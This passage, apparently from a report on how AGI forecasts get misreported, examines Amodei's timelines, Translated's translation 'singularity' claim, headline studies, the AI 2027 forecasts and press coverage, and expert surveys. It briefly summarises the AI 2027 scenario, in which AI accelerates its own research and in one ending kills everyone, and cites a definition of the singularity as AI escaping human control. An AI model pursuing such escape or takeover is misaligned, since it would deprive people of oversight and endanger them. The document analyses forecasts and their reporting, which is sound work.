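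The difference in wording affects how far apart Anthropic and its critics are. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Anthropic had not published a probability of its own, which would have settled what it meant. Some of the company's and Amodei's statements sounded to the author like a probability above 50% and others more like 25%, and the author assumed about 50% for the sake of argument. At 50%, Anthropic considered the event roughly eight times as likely as the critic did, and at 25%, roughly four times.

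In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out, and cited his earlier essay as having said so. But the earlier essay had named a year, and one to two years from January 2026 means January 2027 to January 2028. His earliest date had moved about a year later, which is reasonable as time passes, although he presented the forecast as unchanged.

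Fortune (2026) summarised the new essay near the top of its report with "as soon as the next one to two years" and left out the other half of the sentence. This omission matters less than it would have in 2024, because within weeks Amodei gave Patel roughly even odds on similar dates. By then, a writer who treated the near date as his expectation would have been close to right.

### A translation company and the singularity

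Other people removed the hedges from Goertzel's and Amodei's forecasts, but Translated, a translation company in Rome, exaggerated its own findings. In September 2022 its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, told a machine translation conference in Florida that computers were closing the gap with human translators. About three months later, as MultiLingual reported, the company published the full findings under the title *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*.

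The findings concern time to edit, the number of seconds per word a professional translator takes to check and correct a machine's translation. Translated had records of more than two billion such edits by 136,000 freelancers. It defined the singularity as the point at which checking a machine's translation takes no longer than checking a colleague's translation that needs no correction. That takes about one second per word.

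TNW's *AI translation firm unveils 'world-first' timeline to singularity* (2023) gives the figures behind the forecast. The average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022, or 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, the remaining second would take another 4.7 years, until late 2026 or 2027, which agrees with TNW's "around five years".

The result depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the same two points reaches zero in 2031 or 2032, but checking text always takes some time, so the decline must slow before then. If editing time falls by a constant 7.7% a year, it reaches one second per word in 2030 or 2031. If the gap between machine and human translation shrinks by a constant percentage, it never quite closes, and machine output still takes 1.1 seconds per word to edit around 2040.

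Translated has a reason to prefer the straight line, since its plotted data followed one surprisingly closely. It explains the fit by saying that each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, data and algorithmic improvement, and that these have grown fast enough to keep up. The forecast assumes that this growth will continue.

The sample also limits what the trend can show. It covers six languages with plenty of training data: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The company removed sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, which will include some of the machine's worst failures. It also removed every sentence that needed no editing, even though the study's end point is a translation that needs none. As machine translation improves, this excludes more sentences and leaves the harder ones, so the average could understate progress.

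Machine translation is plainly getting cheaper to correct, and none of these problems would matter much to a customer who only wants to know that. The problem is the inference from translation to general intelligence. Translated says that "many AI researchers" consider translation the closest problem to AGI, because language cannot work without an accurate model of reality. This is partly right, since translating an ambiguous sentence can require knowledge of how the world works. But a system can learn to handle most business documents from many corrected examples and still be unable to plan a project or run an experiment. Time to edit is also no evidence of whether AI can improve its own design, which is what would cause runaway technological change.

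Trombetti told TNW that machines had already matched top translators in some subjects and a few languages, and that they might never do so in some rare languages. That is a sensible description of translation, but it does not fit the singularity. If parity in translation were the singularity, it would already have happened in some languages and might never happen in others.

The meaning of "singularity" grew as the story spread. In a press release of 20 December 2022, Translated (2022) explained it as the time when AI "will equal human intelligence". In the version on its website, Translated (2022) began with the singularity "in artificial intelligence" but two sentences later wrote of "the singularity in translation". Protothema's *Humanity may reach Singularity within just 7 years, trend shows*, a Greek site's version of a story that began at Popular Mechanics, defines it as the moment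 when AI escapes human control. PC Gamer ran the headline *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*, although the company had written that machines "won't ever replace humans" and expected at least ten times as many requests for professional translation.

The date in the most repeated headline was cautious. "Within just 7 years" from January 2023 means by January 2030, two or three years later than a straight-line extrapolation of the company's figures. It matches Trombetti's looser estimate of "within this decade". The headline writers changed the milestone but kept the date or made it later.

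Some reporters were skeptical. TNW called the company's definition questionable, and Futurism pointed out that a firm selling translation had based its claim mainly on one number about translation. The most accurate report, *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, appeared in the trade publication MultiLingual. It said that machine translation would probably match high-performing human translators within six years or so, and its headline went no further. Its writer had to depart from the company's wording, because Translated itself had given a date for the singularity.

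News articles can also present old figures as current. OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) gave the 2022 average of about two seconds as the figure for "today". Under the company's linear forecast, the average should have fallen to about 1.2 seconds by then. Either the figure was four years out of date, or progress had stopped and the forecast had failed.

### What readers remember from headlines

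People who read past the headlines about Goertzel would in most cases have found the likelier years in the text, but experiments suggest that this may not fully correct the first impression. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker and colleagues (2014) gave people factual articles and opinion pieces under headlines that stressed a secondary point instead of the main one, then tested what readers remembered and inferred. The misleading headlines affected both memory and inference, although the articles contained the correct information. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline steers how people interpret the text, and that readers find it hard to revise a first impression.

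The year 2027 was a secondary point in Goertzel's talk, so the headlines about it resemble the ones in the experiment. They also changed the milestone, which is an error and not just a shift in emphasis.

A second experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, tested whether a headline about one person could affect how readers judged another. In it, 47 students read invented crime reports, each with a photograph of someone involved, such as the victim, the culprit or a prosecutor. The headline and opening paragraph were sometimes about someone other than the person pictured. Students generally felt more positive about victims and prosecutors than about culprits, but the headline still influenced how they judged the face.

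Neither experiment used forecasts, so they did not measure how many readers would take 2027 as the expected date after reading that 2029 or 2030 was more likely. Participants also had an article to read, whereas someone scrolling past The National Pulse's headline would have seen "expected" and 2027 without any text to correct either.

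## How a range of probabilities becomes a single date: the AI 2027 forecasts

Goertzel and Amodei each mentioned a date in passing, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put one in the title of *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might overtake people within three years. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the team had pushed its forecast back by years. The team agreed that its dates had moved later, but said the reports had compared the wrong numbers.

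### What the team predicted

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of 2025 to systems that can do all of the company's programming in 2027. Those systems speed up AI research, their successors speed it up further, and this "intelligence explosion" produces superintelligence around the end of that year. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone in 2030, while in the other, developers slow down and humanity survives.

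Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the non-profit AI Futures Project. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time rankings of a forecasting platform run by the research organisation RAND, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Their introduction described the scenario as "one of many possible futures" and compared the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. But they also called it their "best guess" and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, so a reader could take the scenario as either one possibility among many or a prediction.

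Alexander was more direct in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and the others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at that speed or faster. He also mentioned "our 3-5 year timeline", which, counted from April 2025, ends between April 2028 and April 2030, after the scenario's 2027 date.

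When Kokotajlo began the first draft in January 2024, 2027 was his median, but by the time the scenario came out it was only the single year he thought most likely. The AI Futures Project later published a history of both men's medians for AGI. In that history, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than Legg's, based on an average person.

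| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (a rough reconstruction) | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 (August) | 2033 (July) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | about January 2035 |

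### The reports of January 2026

On 31 December 2025 the team released a new forecasting model, with a website where visitors could change the model's settings and see how the predicted dates changed. Articles about a delay appeared within days. On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction that named five outlets and sorted their mistakes into three kinds.

| Outlet | Headline (some shortened) | Errors the team listed |
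|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" | False confidence; old mode against new date; Lifland's settings taken for Kokotajlo's |
| The Independent | "AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds' …" | Old mode against new date; Lifland's settings taken for Kokotajlo's |
| The Washington Post | "The world has a few more years" | Old mode against new date; Lifland's settings taken for Kokotajlo's |
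| Inc | "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027 …" | False confidence |
| Daily Mirror | "… exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity" | False confidence; old mode against new date; Lifland's settings taken for Kokotajlo's |

Some of the headlines have faults that the team did not list. Humanity does not die out in 2027 in the scenario, even in the bad ending, so Inc got both the year and the level of confidence wrong. The Daily Mirror promised an exact date for the end of humanity, but the December update gave no such date. The expert in The Independent's headline was Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford who had no part in the forecast and told the newspaper he disagreed with the timeline.

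#### A possible year reported as a confident prediction

Treating 2027 as a firm prediction changes what the delay means, even if every date in the article is right. If a forecaster who had been 90% sure of an intelligence explosion in 2027 now expected it around 2030, that would be close to admitting a mistake. But Alexander's description implies odds of about 20%. A forecaster who gives those odds already expects the explosion not to happen in 2027, and moving the forecast later only makes it less likely.

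The charge is harder to sustain against The Guardian than against Inc. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". But its opening sentence reported him as saying that autonomous coding would take longer "than he initially predicted", and "some" was too weak, because every team member whose median Alexander described, including Kokotajlo, had a median later than 2027.

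Other sites weakened the hedge further when they rewrote the story. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the team as "backpedaling" and claimed Kokotajlo had explained that 2027 was "only a central estimate" when the scenario came out. A central estimate normally means a median or an average, but Kokotajlo had written that his timelines were already longer than 2027.

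#### An old mode compared with a new median

The delay looks longer or shorter depending on which two dates a reporter compares. The table below follows the team's convention of treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old median with his new one | mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
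| Lifland's old median with his new one | mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| The scenario's year with Kokotajlo's new median | mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old median with Lifland's new one | mid-2028 | January 2035 | 6.5 years |
| The scenario's year with the website's default date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | about 7 years |

Only the first two rows compare a number with an earlier version of the same number. The third starts from the modal year, which adds a year to Kokotajlo's delay that doesn't reflect any change in his views. According to the team, The Washington Post made this comparison, using the new median from one of Kokotajlo's posts on X. The same mistake would add four years to Lifland's delay, turning 3.5 years into 7.5, because his old median was four years after the scenario's date of 2027.

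A reporter could also have fairly compared the old modal year with the new one, but the team had not made the new mode easy to find.

The Independent reported two incompatible delays in its article *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. It said the new modelling implied "about a three-year delay", then gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence, about seven years after the late 2027 date it had given earlier. It also quoted Kokotajlo's estimate of "around 2030" as his explanation of the December update, although he had posted it in November. The article didn't explain how his 2030 estimate related to the model's 2034 date.

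#### Lifland's settings under Kokotajlo's name

The 2034 in these articles was the date the website displayed by default. Until after the articles came out, the model's default inputs were Lifland's estimates, and Lifland expected slower progress than Kokotajlo. A note at the top left of the page identified the settings as Lifland's. Reporters nonetheless presented the date as a change of mind by Kokotajlo, who was the better known of the two and the subject of their articles.

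In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Their medians for AGI were four years apart. Replacing Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's therefore added more to the apparent delay than Kokotajlo's own revision did, and slightly more than Lifland's revision of 3.5 years.

The website produced the default date by setting every input to its median value and running the model once, so the date was not even Lifland's median. A single run like this can give a very different answer from the median of many runs with varying inputs. Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a single run with median inputs gives a total of four years. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median total is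 ten years.

Something like this seems to have happened with the 2034 date. Lifland said his own median for AGI was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's median with his settings. That puts the model's median in mid-2036, two years after the newspapers' date for superintelligence, which should come later than AGI. So the articles exaggerated Kokotajlo's delay by using a date that was too early for Lifland's settings.

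### The team's share of the blame

Most people see a forecast's title, and this one was just "AI" and a year. Journalists were not the only people who misread it. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued against the scenario, and a member of the AI 2027 team replied that if the complaint was that timelines were longer than 2027, "we actually all agree on that". Kokotajlo has since said that of his own three favourite titles, only *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, the one without a year, would have been better.

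The clearest statement of the odds was on Alexander's blog, not in the scenario's introduction. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after the scenario went online, the team added a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been the modal year and that the medians were "somewhat longer". The January reporters could have read the note, but it didn't give a figure for the medians.

The team conceded in its correction that comparing the mode and median was "tricky", since it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings, which reduces the risk of misattribution but makes his forecast look even more like the whole team's.

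The team wrote to each publication's general contact address. Lifland told readers of the AI Futures Project's post that only one publication had replied, and that it denied that anything was wrong with its article. Another commenter advised writing directly to the reporters and their editors, which would probably have worked better.

### Had the forecast moved later?

Both medians were later in January 2026 than in April 2025, and Kokotajlo had written on X that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. A headline such as "AI 2027 team moves its AGI forecasts back by two to four years" would have been accurate without being longer than the ones that ran. The Washington Post's "a few more years" was about right for the size of the change, but it also implied that the world would then end.

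In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They calculated that if this pace continued, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Their actual forecasts were later because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. The grading supports the reports of a delay, but it is hard to reconcile with the impression that the scenario was off by seven years.

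The change also looks smaller over a longer period. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was close to 2030, the year he had given in November 2020 for an AI "point of no return", and Lifland's was about the same as in mid-2024. Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier by roughly four decades and Lifland's by roughly three.

### The forecasts of April and August 2026

The forecasts soon moved earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April 2026 with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, to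 roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. This reversed more than half of the 2.5-year delay in Kokotajlo's median since the scenario came out.

Much of the change came from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR tracks how long a programming task can be, measured by the time a person would need for it, before AI usually fails. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, but they shortened that to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo had also assumed that AI would have to manage tasks that would take a person three years before it could replace programmers. He cut this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

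The August update changed the dates only slightly, but it shows how much they depend on a few inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolated until the speed-up was large enough to make the programmers unnecessary. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2 times and a required speed-up of 20 times. The simple version of the method assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, keeps doubling at a steady rate, for which he chose five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

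months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. The 3.5-month doubling time he derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff gives November 2027 instead. But if AI currently makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he considered roughly a lower bound, the gain has to grow from 0.04 and the date moves to spring 2030. None of these inputs is absurd, so a reporter who gave only one of the three dates would leave out two and a half years of the uncertainty.

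The August post also settled an ambiguity in the earlier forecasts. Some of the team had been predicting what would actually happen, including any government attempt to slow AI down, while others had been assuming no such attempt. From then on, all their dates were for progress "as fast as is technically feasible". A graph that includes both the January and August dates therefore combines forecasts of slightly different things.

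### The shortening of 10 November 2026

Three months later the team made a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human team in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, by their demanding definition, would arrive before 2028. Both of the new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

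A METR report of 5 November had prompted the change. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the increase was due to AI helping with the research. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 implies that AI's help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. In the scenario, AI does not speed up research that much until about five months later.

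The evidence is weaker than the size of the revision might suggest. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and the 80% was explicitly a guess. The team's extrapolations, which used different methods, put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Still, most fell in 2027, including several that did not account for AI speeding up research further.

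If one of the authors is at 50%, the middle of the 35–65% range, that person's median for AGI is the end of 2027. That would be three years earlier than Kokotajlo's January 2026 median and seven years earlier than Lifland's. Each shift would be larger than the one in the other direction between April 2025 and January 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median 2.5 years later and Lifland moved his 3.5 years later.

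The team titled its post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title's only hedge is "looks like", and it omits the condition about a slowdown. "After all" could also lead readers to think that the team had once confidently predicted 2027, an impression it had spent January trying to correct. A newspaper that used the title as its headline would have quoted the forecasters accurately but left out most of their forecast.

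### How the press covered the shortening

The site gentic.news covered the April update in an article by Smith, *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, which correctly reported that the median for coding had moved about 1.5 years earlier. The site labelled the article as AI-generated, and it had 11 views three hours after publication. The article made none of the three errors on the team's January list, since it compared Kokotajlo's old median with his new one and named him as the forecaster.

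The November update reached larger outlets. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on the new forecasts for the defence news site Defense One, and its sister site Nextgov also ran the article. The rest of the headline was "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". "May" and "as soon as" make clear that 2027 is an early possibility, but "superintelligent" raises the standard. The milestone the team thought likely in 2027 was an AI that can replace AI researchers, and even the team's 35–65% figure was for an AI that matches or beats top experts.

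*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网), gave a more detailed account under a headline saying that a superhuman AI researcher "may" come next year. The article kept the condition about a deliberate slowdown, gave METR's margin of error, and warned that the 80% was a subjective estimate. But its summary line said that the forecast had moved forward by five months, which was how far AI's contribution to research had run ahead of the scenario. The forecast had moved by at least a year, since Kokotajlo had gone from even odds by the end of 2028 to better than even by the end of 2027.

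Writers presented both changes as a person reversing himself. The Guardian wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline, and the Chinese headline used 改口, which means to change what one has said. That framing suits a politician better than a forecaster, who is supposed to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It also encourages readers to compare the new forecast with the person's best-known claim. For Kokotajlo, that was 2027, the year in his title, which had not been his median since early 2025.

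The headlines differed most clearly in their subject. In January, four of the five outlets on the team's list mentioned the end of humanity or humanity's last technology, although the news was about a forecasting model. The November post was far more alarming, and the team used it to call for an urgent pause in AI development, but Defense One and ifeng wrote headlines about when the technology would arrive. These are too few articles to show how the press in general handled the two changes, and a defence site has different readers from the Daily Mirror.

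In the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) largely shared the team's alarm, collected other forecasters' revisions, and devoted a section to people who did not believe the November update.

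## How surveys and collections of predictions are reported

The AI 2027 dates come from a few people who work together. Reporters who want the views of AI researchers in general can cite a survey, and the best-known one has answers from 2,778 researchers. It is usually summarized as giving a 50% chance that machines will be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047. Researchers' answers to another question in the survey, which means almost the same thing, put the date at 2116.

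### How the 2023 survey produced a date

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the survey in October 2023 and describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited every author they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals, rather than deciding for themselves who counted as an expert. They sent around 20,000 invitations, according to Grace (2025) in *FAQ*. About 15% of those invited took part, which is ordinary for a survey this large.

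A low response rate biases a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The team offered payment, and the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk had no special reason to reply. Even so, researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond. They expected human-level AI sooner than others did, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts therefore probably did not dominate the results, but most answers came from people who knew AI well and had made no special study of its timing.

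The survey's main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These tasks include physical work, so HLMI is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI.

Each of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave three pairs of a date and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves to get a single probability for each year. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047.

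An average forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 doesn't mean that half the researchers expect it by then. Suppose five researchers put the chance at 5%, 10%, 45%, 95% and 95%. The average is 50%, but only two of the five think HLMI by that year is more likely than not.

Respondents' actual answers also varied widely. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw data on how many years respondents thought it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The answer was seven years at the 15th percentile and 50 years at the 85th. The chart in the original paper has a narrow band around the average curve. The band shows how precisely a sample of this size measures the average, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the range of opinion.

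The average curve also spans decades, giving HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and not reaching 80% until 2110. The 80% figure comes from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, and their median answer was 20. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI arriving within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. Since the team split respondents at random, the second figure should have been close to 50%. The first group's combined forecast reaches 50% in about 2040 and the second group's in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

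### Every task or every occupation

Grace's team also asked a random subset of 774 respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

| Measure | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance, median answer | 20 | 70 |
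| Chance within 20 years, median answer | 30% | 2% |
| Year in which the combined forecast reaches 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a set of tasks, or one complicated task. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is what high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means, they can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the respondents put full automation 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not a fluke of one sample.

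Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had to predict when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined such a job may well choose a later date. Whatever the cause, respondents do not seem to have had a settled view.

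People who cite a date from the survey mostly use the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 academic works that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. The sample is small and covers scholarly writing rather than news, but the AIMultiple list, which journalists use, also gives only the HLMI date. The survey team is not much to blame, since AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, pointed out in its summary that the two questions "got very different answers".

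A writer who gives both dates can still misexplain the gap between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports 2047 and 2116 correctly, but adds that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents were told to ignore adoption, so slow deployment is not a good explanation for the later date.

Adamczewski proposes merging the answers to the two questions, with equal weight, and publishing one result. He also uses the median probability for each year instead of the average the original team used. His version gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that one number will always spread furthest, and that publishing two lets readers pick whichever suits them. The objection is that 2073 is not the answer to either question, and averaging two conflicting opinions can't produce a considered one.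 Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the merger. His advice to avoid a single year is easier to accept, because "between 2048 and 2103" fits in a headline and shows readers how unsure the researchers were.

### Is there a newer edition?

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when AI Impacts published her FAQ on 31 October 2025. The 2026 review, written early in the year, treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. It cited the survey as "Grace et al., 2025" because the paper did not appear in a journal until October 2025. A reader who goes by that date will think the answers are two years more recent than they are.

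The survey is no longer the largest either. Grace mentions one from 2025 with 53% more respondents, although only 4% of the people contacted replied. Another was in the news in November 2026. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That finding concerns policy and doesn't update the 2047 date.

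Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for HLMI among people who took part in its 2025 forecasting exercise. Its definition of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks, which accounts for some of the difference from 2047. But the participants had also chosen to spend their time forecasting AI, and the project calls their timelines "fairly aggressive".

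### The LEAP panel and its conditional 2050

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a selected group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Most are not AI scientists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. An economist may judge the spread of AI through offices better than a computer scientist would, but most readers will take "AI experts" in a headline to mean people who build AI.

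In Wave 8, 205 experts answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition they used, a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that OpenAI kept for internal use, like the one Altman predicted for the end of 2026, would not qualify however capable it was. A footnote in the post gives a different standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so even a careful reporter could copy the wrong definition.

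The experts gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, they gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The condition makes a large difference. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%:

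0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have it for the other. Still, "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" overstates what they said. The question was also about the panel's agreement, which could come some years after the technology. If a system met the definition in 2045 and panelists argued about it until 2050, the correct answer would be 2050.

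Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives LEAP's definition and the 2050 median in the opening summary, but not the 80%. The article is mainly about an investor's annual report that had just predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee rightly asks how anyone could grade such a forecast. Dilmegani keeps the phrase "conditional on AGI occurring" but also leaves out the 80%, so a reader can't tell whether the condition matters.

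LEAP's organisers misreported the answers to one of their own survey questions. They announced that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but they had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a blogger called titotal, points out that someone who was sure progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if they expected nearly a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The organisers corrected the wording, including in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that the mistake did not affect their main findings.

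Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI will progress. In Wave 8 the experts also predicted the longest software task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecast therefore allowed for only about 18 more minutes of progress in almost eight months, though one benchmark is weak evidence about 2050.

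### What is in the "8,590 predictions"

Dilmegani's AIMultiple list had a larger number in its title than any survey. The title included "8,590 Predictions Analyzed" in May 2025, and the number had risen to 10,000 by November 2026. The 8,590 total can be reconstructed exactly from Dilmegani's own figures.

| | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 5,288 | more than 6,000 |
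| Entries on forecasting sites and prediction markets | 3,290 | 3,900 |
| Named individuals | 12 | 18 |
| Total in the title | 8,590 | 10,000 |
| Where most surveys put the 50% date | 2040 to 2061 | 2047 to 2061 |
| The page's short answer on when AGI will arrive | around 2040 (researchers), around 2030 (entrepreneurs) | late 2020s to early 2030s |

The 3,290 entries in the earlier version were answers to four questions on Metaculus, and anyone who answered all four would be counted four times. One question was about a long Turing test and another about "weakly general" AI. A third asked when top forecasters would expect AGI, so its answers were forecasts of other people's forecasts. It would be false to describe the total as "8,590 scientists", since 38% of it came from a website open to the public, though Metaculus users may well predict better than AI researchers.

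More than 70% of the survey respondents (3,868) answered nearly the same questions from the same team, in Grace's surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The other surveys used different milestones. One was about machines that could do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, and another was about machines that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for.

The answers also come from different periods. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The survey took place about a decade before ChatGPT, and some respondents have presumably changed their minds since, but their old answers still count towards the total in 2026.

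Combining many independent guesses can cancel out individual errors, but only if the guesses are about the same thing. If 100 people expect AI to pass a Turing test in 2028 and another 100 expect it to replace all workers in 2060, the average is 2044, which nobody predicted for either event. With a larger sample, the average would look more authoritative but be just as meaningless.

AIMultiple's graph shows a weighted average for each year, calculated separately for surveys, markets and individuals rather than for everyone together. The data it offers for download has 274 points, so most of the "predictions" come from people whose answers were combined in published summaries, and AIMultiple analysed those summaries.

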